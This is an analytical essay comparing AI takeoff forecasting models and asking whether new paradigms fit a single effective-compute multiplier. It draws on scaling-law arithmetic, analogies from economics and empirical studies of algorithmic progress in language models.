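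The model assumes that research taste improves smoothly with effective compute, at a rate the team estimated from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various measures. This assumption and the METR trend provide most of the model's continuity. They matter because in most simulations software contributes more than compute to progress towards AGI. A new paradigm much better at coding than at choosing experiments, or the reverse, would break the relationship between the stages.

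With Lifland's settings, the model forecasts an automated coder in late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid-2032 after considering what the model leaves out. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median to mid-2028 and that Lifland's had shifted by a similar amount.

### What the modellers say about the assumption

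Davidson states this assumption explicitly in the summary of his 2023 report, where he writes that developers in his framework reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". He separately lists as a limitation the assumption that capabilities improve continuously with research effort. He tentatively gave a 6% chance to a jump around human level equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and he raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because of possible jumps.

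The table compares the length of takeoff in his simulations with his own view after these and other adjustments.

| Chance of a takeoff this short or shorter | Simulations | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's adjustments hardly change the median but make both extremes more likely. He lengthened the slow end mainly for practical reasons, such as delays in deploying AI and gathering data. His strongest case for a slow takeoff also includes a bottleneck missing from the model, the need for new algorithmic paradigms. He adjusted the fast end to account for jumps. A new paradigm that began with mediocre results and then improved at a faster rate would need a different correction.

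In Forethought's paper, Davidson and Houlden say they do not model superhuman AI finding qualitatively new forms of progress, or the current paradigm running out soon after ASARA. They conclude that they underestimate the chances of both very fast and very slow outcomes. Their main finding is that progress over a full year won't be 30 times faster than its recent pace "absent a major paradigm shift". Without such a shift, 30 years of progress would require gains of about 30 orders of magnitude, nearly twice as many as their highest ceiling allows. They consider a paradigm shift the more likely route to that pace, but give it no probability. Their 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year is therefore best read as an estimate that assumes the current paradigm continues.

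*GATE* gives the most detailed account of what effective compute leaves out. Erdil and colleagues distinguish improvements that reduce the compute needed for tasks AI can already do from breakthroughs that make new tasks possible. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, saves compute but adds few new abilities. A new architecture might make new tasks possible while hardly reducing the compute needed for others. An innovation could also save more compute on large models than on small ones. Because GATE leaves out these differences, Erdil and colleagues warn that automation could come earlier or later than it predicts. They keep the single measure because they think researchers understand the relationship between the two kinds of progress too poorly to model them separately. GATE's ceiling on software improvements also refers to the current paradigm of deep learning.

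In the standard version of GATE, the planner knows in advance how automation will respond to compute. In an optional setting, investors consider several possible curves for this response and revise their beliefs as results come in. This can represent people discovering that AI is more powerful than they expected. To represent a paradigm change, the curve itself would have to change during the simulation because of a discovery.

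The AI Futures Project separates its calculations from the question of whether the current paradigm can scale to AGI or lacks something such as continual learning. Its review of forecasting methods treats that question as a matter for informed judgment. The adjustments Lifland describes are for unknown errors, data shortages, automated hardware research and a possible shift towards research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo discusses new paradigms in his commentary, for example in his idea of assigning them a yearly probability.

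Kokotajlo also gives an argument for smooth curves. If AI will one day jump ahead of people on coding tasks of every length, but nobody knows when, the probability that the jump has happened by a given date still rises fairly smoothly. A smooth curve can therefore reasonably summarise a forecaster's uncertainty about an abrupt event. It is less suitable for simulating what happens next, because the consequences of a jump depend on when it occurs. Kokotajlo half suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, since a lot of compute would have accumulated by then and the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, takeoffs are faster in the simulations where AI arrives sooner.

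### The six models compared

The dates below are forecasts made at different times for different milestones, so the gaps between them do not measure disagreement alone.

| Model | What turns research into capability | Where continuity enters | Treatment of a new paradigm | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (Cotra, 2020) | Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | Algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate | A gain in efficiency, with no date of its own | Transformative AI in 2050 (median) |
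| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson, 2023) | Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do | Fixed thresholds for 20% and 100% of tasks | Excluded in the summary; probabilities adjusted by hand for jumps | Takeoff of about 3 years; full automation possible in 2043, or in the late 2020s to early 2030s with newer data |
| *GATE* (March 2025) | Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do | The share rises evenly with each tenfold increase | Breakthroughs that open new abilities listed as a limitation | AGI in 2034 with median parameters |
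| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast (April 2025) | A speed multiplier shortens the time between milestones | The multiplier rises smoothly | New designs in the scenario, no separate term in the forecast | Each doubling of research speed takes 0.64 to 0.78 times as long as the last |
| Forethought (August 2025) | The growth law raises software, and so effective compute | Each doubling of effective compute is worth as much as before | Listed as a limitation that affects both extremes | About 60% for over 3 years of progress in one year, and 20% for over 10 |
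| AI Futures Model (AI Futures Project, December 2025) | Effective compute improves coding and research taste | The METR trend and steady gains in taste | Left to judgment and discussed in Kokotajlo's commentary | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2032 (Lifland); Kokotajlo moved to mid-2028 in early 2026 |

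## When a single multiplier can represent a new paradigm

Any of the six models could record a new paradigm as a large gain in software, provided one number is enough to describe the gain. Whether it is enough depends on what the discovery does to the scaling law. A common form of that law is

error = floor + A × compute^(−a)

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The coefficient A sets the size of the rest of the error, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. A discovery can change any of these three numbers.

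Take an imaginary test on which the old method's error, in per cent, is

error = 10 + 40 × (C/C0)^(−0.5)

where C is training compute and C0 is a reference amount. The old method gets half the answers wrong at C0 and 20% wrong at 16 × C0, and it never gets below 10%. Each fourfold increase in compute halves the part of the error above the floor. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain from three possible discoveries.

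| Compute used by the new method | A falls from 40 to 20 | Exponent rises from 0.5 to 1 | Floor falls from 10 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 16 × C0 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 49 × C0 | 4 | 49 | 64 |
| 100 × C0 | 4 | 100 | infinite |
| 10,000 × C0 | 4 | 10,000 | infinite |

### A lower A shifts the curve

Halving A halves the error above the floor at every scale. The old method needs four times the compute to do the same, so the gain is 4 everywhere. In general,

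gain = (old A / new A)^(1/a)

and C does not appear in the formula. If we plot the error above the floor on logarithmic axes, each method gives a straight line, and the new line is the old one moved sideways. A forecaster can measure the gain once, at whatever scale is cheapest, and multiply all later compute by it.

Such a gain can be huge. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of about 0.09 for a modern transformer predicting text. With an exponent of 0.1, halving A has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2^10, or about 1,000. That would be a major discovery, but still a refinement, because the old scaling law would work after one correction.

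### A larger exponent makes the gain grow

A larger exponent tilts the line. Suppose the old and new lines cross at C0, and call the new exponent a′. The old method matches the new one when it uses an amount of compute C′ such that

(C′/C0)^a = (C/C0)^a′

which gives

gain = C′/C = (C/C0)^(a′/a − 1)

If the exponent doubles, the gain is C/C0, so it is 100 at 100 × C0 and 10,000 at 10,000 × C0. A forecaster who measured the gain at the smaller scale and applied it to the larger one would underestimate the new method's effective compute by a factor of 100.

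Below C0, the new method does worse than the old one. At half of C0, it gets 90% of answers wrong on the imaginary test, compared with about 67% for the old method. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could miss an algorithm like this, because they would have to pay for a large training run before it showed any advantage.

When the exponent changes, the size of the gain at a given amount of compute depends on which method used that compute. Gundlach and colleagues express the gain as a function of the old method's compute, while the ratio C′/C is a function of the new method's. The old method at 10,000 × C0 matches the new one at 100 × C0, so the gain "at 10,000 × C0" is 100 if the old method used that compute. If the new method used it, the gain is 10,000. With a uniform multiplier, the gain is the same in either case.

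None of this depends on measuring error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one measure of capability and relates it to training compute by

capability = k × log(compute) + b

A discovery that raises b adds the same amount of capability at every level of training compute, so a single multiplier can represent it. If a discovery raises k instead, the gain grows with compute, so a company that kept its training compute fixed would get a one-time improvement and would have to buy more chips to gain more. The paper's main estimates of algorithmic progress assume that all of it comes from increases in b.

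Forecasters also rely on a uniform multiplier when they substitute one measurement for another. Scaling-law experiments measure how much capability rises when a developer adds compute. Cunningham and colleagues use the result to estimate how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and note that this is valid only if the model multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, the experiments measure only the effect of compute.

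A small change in the exponent may not matter in a short forecast. If the exponent rises by 0.1, the gain grows by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, which is negligible next to the forecast's other uncertainties. Over ten orders of magnitude of compute, however, the gain grows tenfold. Researchers disagree about how much real exponents have changed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) concluded that the effect was negligible, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found a clear difference between the exponents of LSTMs and transformers.

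### A lower floor makes the gain infinite

Lowering the floor from 10% to 5% gives unremarkable gains at first, 1.3 at C0 and 4 at 16 × C0. At 64 × C0, the new method's error falls to 10%, which the old method approaches but never reaches, so from there on the gain has no finite value. A forecaster who tested the discovery only at 16 × C0 would have recorded a gain of 4, the same as for halving A, and could not have used that number to distinguish the two changes.

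Whether a discovery can lower the floor depends on the task. In text prediction, the floor comes from the text itself, since even a perfect predictor can't be sure what a writer will put next. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a property of the data, the same for every model, and their fits for LSTMs and two versions of the transformer all give it nearly the same value. If they are right, no new architecture can lower it. Text prediction errors are convenient for fitting scaling laws, but they would not reveal a discovery that lowers the floor on another task.

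In other tasks, the method sets the floor. A model that learns only from text written before an election can only guess who won, however much compute its developer used. A much smaller model with a search engine can look up the answer. Similarly, a system that retains nothing from one day to the next has a floor on any job that depends on yesterday's work, which a system that learns as it goes may not have. If a forecaster entered the discovery of a method that removes the floor as a gain of, say, 10^20 to stand in for infinity, the takeoff model would also predict enormous improvements in every other skill that depends on effective compute.

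### Several capabilities

Each capability has its own curve. Write f_i(C) for the old method's performance on capability i, and g_i(C) for the new method's. A single multiplier m describes the discovery only if

g_i(C) = f_i(m × C)

for every capability and every amount of compute in the forecast. All the curves have to shift, and they have to shift by the same factor.

Suppose a new method improves code writing as much as multiplying training compute by 1,000 would, and improves the choice of experiments as much as multiplying it by 10 would. Each capability's curve against compute keeps its shape, so one multiplier can describe each capability on its own. But a new system trained with 10^26 FLOP writes code like an old model trained with 10^29 FLOP and chooses experiments like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, and no old model has that combination of skills.

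The geometric mean of the two gains, 1,000 in coding and 10 in choosing experiments, is 100, which gives the new system an effective compute of 10^28 FLOP. If automating AI research takes the skill of an old 10^28 FLOP model in both activities, a forecaster who uses this average will wrongly conclude that the system can do it. The system is not good enough at choosing experiments, and its developer would need ten times as much compute to reach that level. Using the lower gain would correct the date of full automation, but would understate how much the system's excellent coding speeds up research before then.

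The strongest evidence for using a single number is that capabilities have tended to improve together. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that a few underlying dimensions explain much of the variation in language models' test scores. Within certain families of models, these dimensions rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. This supports using a few numbers, or perhaps just one for rough work. But the models in each family share a training recipe, which may explain the pattern, so a different kind of system might not follow it.

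Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones enter their condition for accelerating progress in algorithms. Broad capabilities could lag behind if better algorithms help them less and less, for example because practical work lacks training data. AI would then improve rapidly at optimizing AI while doing much less for the rest of the economy. A model with a single level of capability can't produce that outcome unless it includes a separate reason for the economy to respond slowly.

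A single multiplier can also be inadequate for a single capability if training has several parts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of what it was, so training as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. Even an unlimited improvement to that process would only double overall efficiency unless the other process also improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than others, and they think progress may therefore come in spurts that fade as the neglected parts become the bottleneck. The size of a gain then depends on what else researchers have already improved.

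### Davidson's reply to a reader

In Forethought's summary of the model, Davidson and Houlden offer an alternative to 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains: a paradigm shift that "enables massive progress without significant increases in effective compute". A reader asked how this was possible, since any improvement in capabilities is an increase in effective compute if forecasters define the term by how much more compute the old paradigm would need. The reader wondered if Davidson meant that no amount of compute in the old paradigm would match the new one, which would make the increase infinite.

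Davidson replied that he was thinking of a different case, a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute might increase capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. Progress would look enormous when measured in the old paradigm's effective compute, but might amount to only a couple of orders of magnitude when measured within the new paradigm.

His example implies a large difference between the two measures. A hundredfold increase in compute is about 6.6 doublings. If each doubling is worth three orders of magnitude, the total is about 20 orders of magnitude of old effective compute. Physical compute accounts for two of them, and the change of paradigm accounts for the other 18. The 30 orders of magnitude in Forethought's sentence would take ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement in the new paradigm.

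The reader was describing a lower floor, while Davidson was describing a larger exponent. Since 1,000 is close to 2^10, the exponent in his new paradigm is about ten times the old one. That is far outside anything researchers have measured, and he offered it as an illustration without claiming it was likely. But it does explain the sentence, which is consistent if "effective compute" refers to the new paradigm's scale and contradictory if it refers to the old one's.

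Gundlach and colleagues describe a milder version of the same problem with real architectures. They consider a series of transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, and assume that developers train each new model with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The models are the same in both comparisons, so any estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress should specify its baseline.

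The choice of scale also affects r, the returns to software research. Suppose improvements in Davidson's new paradigm get harder to find at the rate in Forethought's median estimate, with β = 0.25 for software measured on the new scale. Each doubling on that scale counts as about ten doublings on the old one, so β is 0.025 on the old scale. If research labour still rises in proportion to software on the old scale, r is about 12 instead of 1.2. A forecaster can use either scale, but can't keep the old value of r after the change.

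### The same distinction in economics

Economists have a similar distinction between kinds of technical change. A production function F gives output Y from inputs such as capital K and labour L. When technical change is factor-augmenting, the function stays the same but each unit of an input counts for more. If better tools let one worker do the work of two, for example, output becomes

Y = F(K, 2 × L)

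Effective compute treats software in the same way, as something that makes each FLOP count for more.

Technical change can also alter the function itself. Peretto and Seater (2013), in *Factor-eliminating technical change*, study an economy with the production function

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where α is now capital's weight in production. Companies in their model spend money on research to change the exponents, and the model deliberately leaves out any augmentation of labour. Capital can accumulate indefinitely and labour can't, so at first the economy runs into diminishing returns as it adds capital to a fixed workforce. Research that raises α makes production depend less on labour, and the economy can move from a technology that couldn't support perpetual growth to one that can.

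One can still describe such a change as augmentation. If α rises from 1/3 to 1/2, output is the same as if α had stayed at 1/3 and each worker had become (K/L)^(1/4) times as productive. That multiplier is 2 with 16 units of capital per worker and 10 with 10,000 units. It grows with capital per worker, just as the gain from a larger exponent in a scaling law grows with compute.

Economists often use the simpler description because it works well for steady growth. A theorem Hirofumi Uzawa published in 1961 implies that when output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates, economists can represent technical change as labour-augmenting, even if the true production function is changing in some other way. This is guaranteed only along the steady path, so the representation could give the wrong answer if capital suddenly stopped growing.

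### What the redescription can predict

A defender of effective compute can reply to these examples that any gain is still equivalent to some amount of compute used with the old method, as long as that method could eventually have matched it. This is true by definition. Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual calculation to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that remains after economists account for capital and labour. Forecasters can always work out how much of AI's improvement the added compute explains and attribute the remainder to algorithms, whatever caused it.

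A multiplier becomes a prediction when the forecaster applies it to a case that wasn't used to calculate it. Suppose a new method has a multiplier of 50 on coding tests at 10^25 FLOP. If the same multiplier gives the right scores at 10^27 FLOP, or on tests of scientific reasoning, the forecaster has learned something about the method. A forecaster who has to calculate a new multiplier for each scale and each test is only recording the results.

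A single multiplier can predict well even when the exponent has changed, if compute keeps growing at a steady rate. A larger exponent then makes effective compute grow at a faster but still steady rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this fact to defend its single coefficient for algorithmic progress, because in its framework changing the exponent multiplies one of the growth rates by a constant. A forecaster who extrapolates the overall trend may therefore predict well without knowing why it is steep.

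A single multiplier can mislead when compute leaves its trend. Suppose researchers double the exponent once and discover nothing afterwards, while training compute grows fivefold a year. Effective compute, measured on the old scale, then grows 25-fold a year. A forecaster who divides out the physical compute will conclude that software is also improving fivefold a year. But all of that apparent progress comes from using a better method at ever larger scales, so it stops immediately if the company holds its compute fixed. Many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion hold compute fixed and assume that software can keep improving.

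Cunningham and colleagues give a more extreme example. They measure algorithms and training compute in units that make them comparable, and suppose that

capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

With 1,000 units of compute, improving algorithms from 100 to 1,000 units raises capability tenfold, but improving them further to 10,000 has no effect until the company gets more compute. While algorithms are the smaller of the two, this model gives the same results as multiplying them together, so no one could detect the limit using data from that period.

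They also suggest a reason why fixed compute might slow software progress less than this example implies. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and could test their ideas on large runs. If the supply of chips were fixed, human or AI researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Software progress could then continue, but its speed would depend on how hard those algorithms are to find, and past progress made while compute was growing rapidly is weak evidence about that.

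## What measured algorithmic progress shows

Takeoff models usually base their rate of software progress on studies of past AI systems. The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT. They gathered test results showing how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, another standard text collection. About 231 of the models were documented in enough detail to use.

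### A rate that assumes uniform multipliers

Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law in which error depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They then let the date stretch both quantities:

effective parameters = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective data = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates to estimate. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at g_N + g_D even if nobody buys more chips. The preferred fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

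These equations give every model of a given date the same multiplier, regardless of its size or developer. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equations, including three that allowed for different or changing exponents, by how well each predicted held-back results. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those results, and the three alternatives typically explained between 88% and 91%. The data therefore favoured a uniform multiplier only slightly.

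At this rate, better methods would have produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and that recent innovations might do little for a very small model.

They also estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a factor to the equation that lowers a transformer's error by the same proportion at every scale. The estimated reduction was 4.6%, equivalent to using about 7.2 times the compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. This gain barely changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25, but the form of the equation allows little change. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown had found a much larger gain on one task, English-to-French translation, where a transformer matched a 2014 design with 61 times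 less compute.

One of their checks suggests that progress was less steady. When they fitted separate rates before and after a cutoff year, progress was much faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. The other cutoffs they tried between 2016 and 2020 made little difference. The data before 2017 are sparse, so they did not treat this as strong evidence of a sudden speed-up.

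### Why the estimates disagree

Newer estimates are mostly higher and no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, uses a combined capability score for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To separate software from compute, it compares models of different sizes that share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. Better software added another 0.297 units a year among the most capable models, which gives

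yearly gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The slope appears in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it greatly change the estimated yearly gain. The gain is a factor of about 4 with LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20 and about 20 with LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12. Including statistical error, the full range is 1 to 50. If the slopes really differ between families, no single multiplier relates the families, but four models per family are too few to distinguish a real difference from noise. The paper does not explain the low LLaMA 3.1 slope, and it assumes a common slope because better data is lacking.

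In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed the wider literature and found estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers choose a level of performance and plot the compute that successive models needed to reach it. With few data points, this method occasionally gives absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Other researchers fit equations like those in the 2024 paper, which can give wrong results if an assumption fails. Parker Whitfill pointed out that the 2024 equations assume all developers have equally good software at any date, when in fact some have better methods and may also train larger models. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his estimate. His best guess, which includes improvements made after pretraining, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

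People also disagree about what counts as software progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods brought about a fourfold gain a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suspects that figures like this count some hardware growth twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40% because the larger number is harder to connect. Its engineers do the work needed to get back to 60%, which only lets the added hardware perform as expected. If the company records that work as a 1.5-fold software gain and also counts all the new chips at 60% utilisation, it overstates its effective compute by 50%.

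Distillation causes a different accounting problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the performance of a larger model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute Google used to train BERT. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, so a developer can't use the same ratio to predict how much compute it would need to train a model better than any existing one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its estimates for a similar reason.

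### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption of uniform gains by training old and new designs. They started with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error.

| Change from older to newer practice | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
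| Rescaling the network's internal values before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | Under 1.05 |

Together, these changes can yield less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reversed four of the changes but kept the newer adjustment rule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured advantage was only 1.33 times using fitted curves, or 2.7 times using individual training runs. They suggest that components work best with others of their own generation. A forecaster who multiplies the gains from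 a series of papers could therefore overestimate total progress even if each paper's result is correct.

The main experiment compared transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and older LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Above the error floor, the scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers' curves are almost parallel, so the changes made since 2017 behave much like a uniform multiplier, but the LSTM's curve is clearly shallower. These exponents imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a lenient error target and 29-fold at a stricter one, and by extrapolation it reaches about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

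A second gain that grows with scale came from correcting how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised them to put most of any increase into bigger models. For ten times the compute, their recipe was about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues replaced this advice with the rule that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, now called Chinchilla scaling after their model. Developers could follow the new rule without changing the network's design. The correction matters little at moderate scales, where the two recipes give similar models, and matters more at larger scales, where they diverge.

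Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms, the natural measure for gains that multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period.

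Most of the individual changes the researchers tested behaved like uniform multipliers, but those changes were small. The total is much less certain than this pattern. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when the researchers varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter in each direction, keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

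### Replies and a 2026 experiment

Ho finds the case for scale-dependence persuasive but objects to how far the results are extrapolated. According to Epoch AI's review, the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. The dependence on scale might itself change in between. Gundlach and colleagues also worry that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, because researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. However, earlier work on speech models also found steeper scaling for transformers, although studies of some other architectures found little change in exponents.

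Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues' paper may understate the effect. They gave mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2, while two papers that studied its scaling found gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. These figures are hard to reconcile, but both papers found that the gain increases with compute. If so, the gain from mixture-of-experts, the largest of those treated as uniform, depends on scale, as the transformer's does.

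Byrnes accepts most of the paper's account. He guesses that, apart from a well-tuned transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that recently matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning to particular chips for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. This breakdown is consistent with the total drop but doesn't establish how much each factor contributed.

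Byrnes is interested in past efficiency gains because they may indicate how quickly the next paradigm would improve. If researchers quickly get most of the efficiency a design can offer, a new kind of AI might also reach nearly its full performance soon after its discovery, which would support his view that progress under a brain-like paradigm would need little research. If each design instead takes many thousands of person-years to refine, a new paradigm should improve more gradually. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first possibility, but he considers the analogy weak.

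In a separate experiment, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) took one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, combined them in a grid and trained the combinations from scratch. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP. The models were scored on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At the largest scale, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, and making the same change to the recipe gave 3.7. Changing both improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year.

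The combined gain is smaller than the separate gains suggest. The combined gain of 1.57 per year compounds to a factor of about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives about 44. Patel and Han consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply when converted to compute-equivalent gains, and here they seem not to.

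Their experiment supports the finding that recent changes to model recipes produce modest gains at small scale. All their recipes are transformers, starting with GPT-2's, so the experiment does not test the LSTM comparison that most of Gundlach and colleagues' total depends on. The recipe changes may still have been important. Patel and Han think the changes mainly made larger training runs possible, for example by preventing the numerical failures that ruin long runs. Such a change may not help at 10^19 FLOP but be indispensable at a scale where training would otherwise fail.

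The benefit of better data may instead shrink with scale. Careful filtering helps a small model avoid wasting its limited capacity on junk. A large model can absorb more text, and its developer may run out of filtered text and have to repeat it. Forethought's notes cite a paper that found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The largest gain that Patel and Han measured might therefore be much smaller at the frontier. Their text collections also come mostly from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can't keep producing gains forever.

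Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) goes further and attributes most algorithmic progress to better data, though Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024. Ho thinks data plausibly explains much of the measured progress, since companies spend billions of dollars on it. He is not yet convinced that its effect is large enough, because some studies that try to exclude distillation and synthetic text still find very fast progress.

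### Gains that differ by task

Tests of text prediction can't measure some of the most important recent changes. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute. Gundlach and colleagues, who report the estimate, add that reasoning models cost substantially more to run. This matters for takeoff models in which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. A tenfold gain from reasoning makes each researcher more capable but also more expensive to run, so it isn't equivalent to making the old researchers ten times cheaper.

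The gain from reasoning may also depend on the scale of the underlying model. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning if it never succeeds. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to earn some reward on their own. Forethought's notes report that small models tend to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and describe a strong dependence on scale as likely. No one has yet measured the gain as a clean function of compute. Doing so would be difficult, partly because reasoning training is valuable for skills that carry over to unfamiliar problems, and researchers have no agreed way to measure those skills.

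Patel and Han's grid contains simpler examples of gains that depend on the test. At 10^19 FLOP, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, a later open model, scores worse on OLMES than the GPT-2 recipe but predicts held-out text better. Noise in the test scores may explain some of this. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, does worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English, so much of what a model learns from patents and code may not help. The ranking could well be different on a programming test.

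The differences among finished models are fairly small, so a single capability score summarises today's models reasonably well, though it hides some specialisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts each model's test results from such a score. For tests with more than 40 results, these predictions explain about 81% of the variation on average. The errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on images.

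### What remains when compute stops growing

If gains depend on scale, a rate measured while compute was growing will overstate progress at fixed compute. In its notes, Forethought calculates the difference from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 2017 and 2025, better algorithms gave a 21,400-fold gain with the historical growth in compute, but a 155-fold gain for a developer that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The table compares the corresponding doubling times with other measurements, including Patel and Han's yearly factors, converted to doubling times.

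| Measurement | Training compute | Period | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Growing | 2012–2023 | 8.4 months |
| Forethought's notes, with growing compute | Growing | 2017–2025 | 7 months |
| Forethought's notes, with fixed compute | 10^18 FLOP | 2017–2025 | 13 months |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | Up to 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 18 months |
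| Patel and Han, recipes only | Up to 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 39 months |

Even the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A developer that already had transformers in 2017, and stayed at a scale where Chinchilla scaling made no difference, would have gained only the remaining factor of 2.6 by 2023, or one doubling about every four years. Gundlach and colleagues did not include data in the total.

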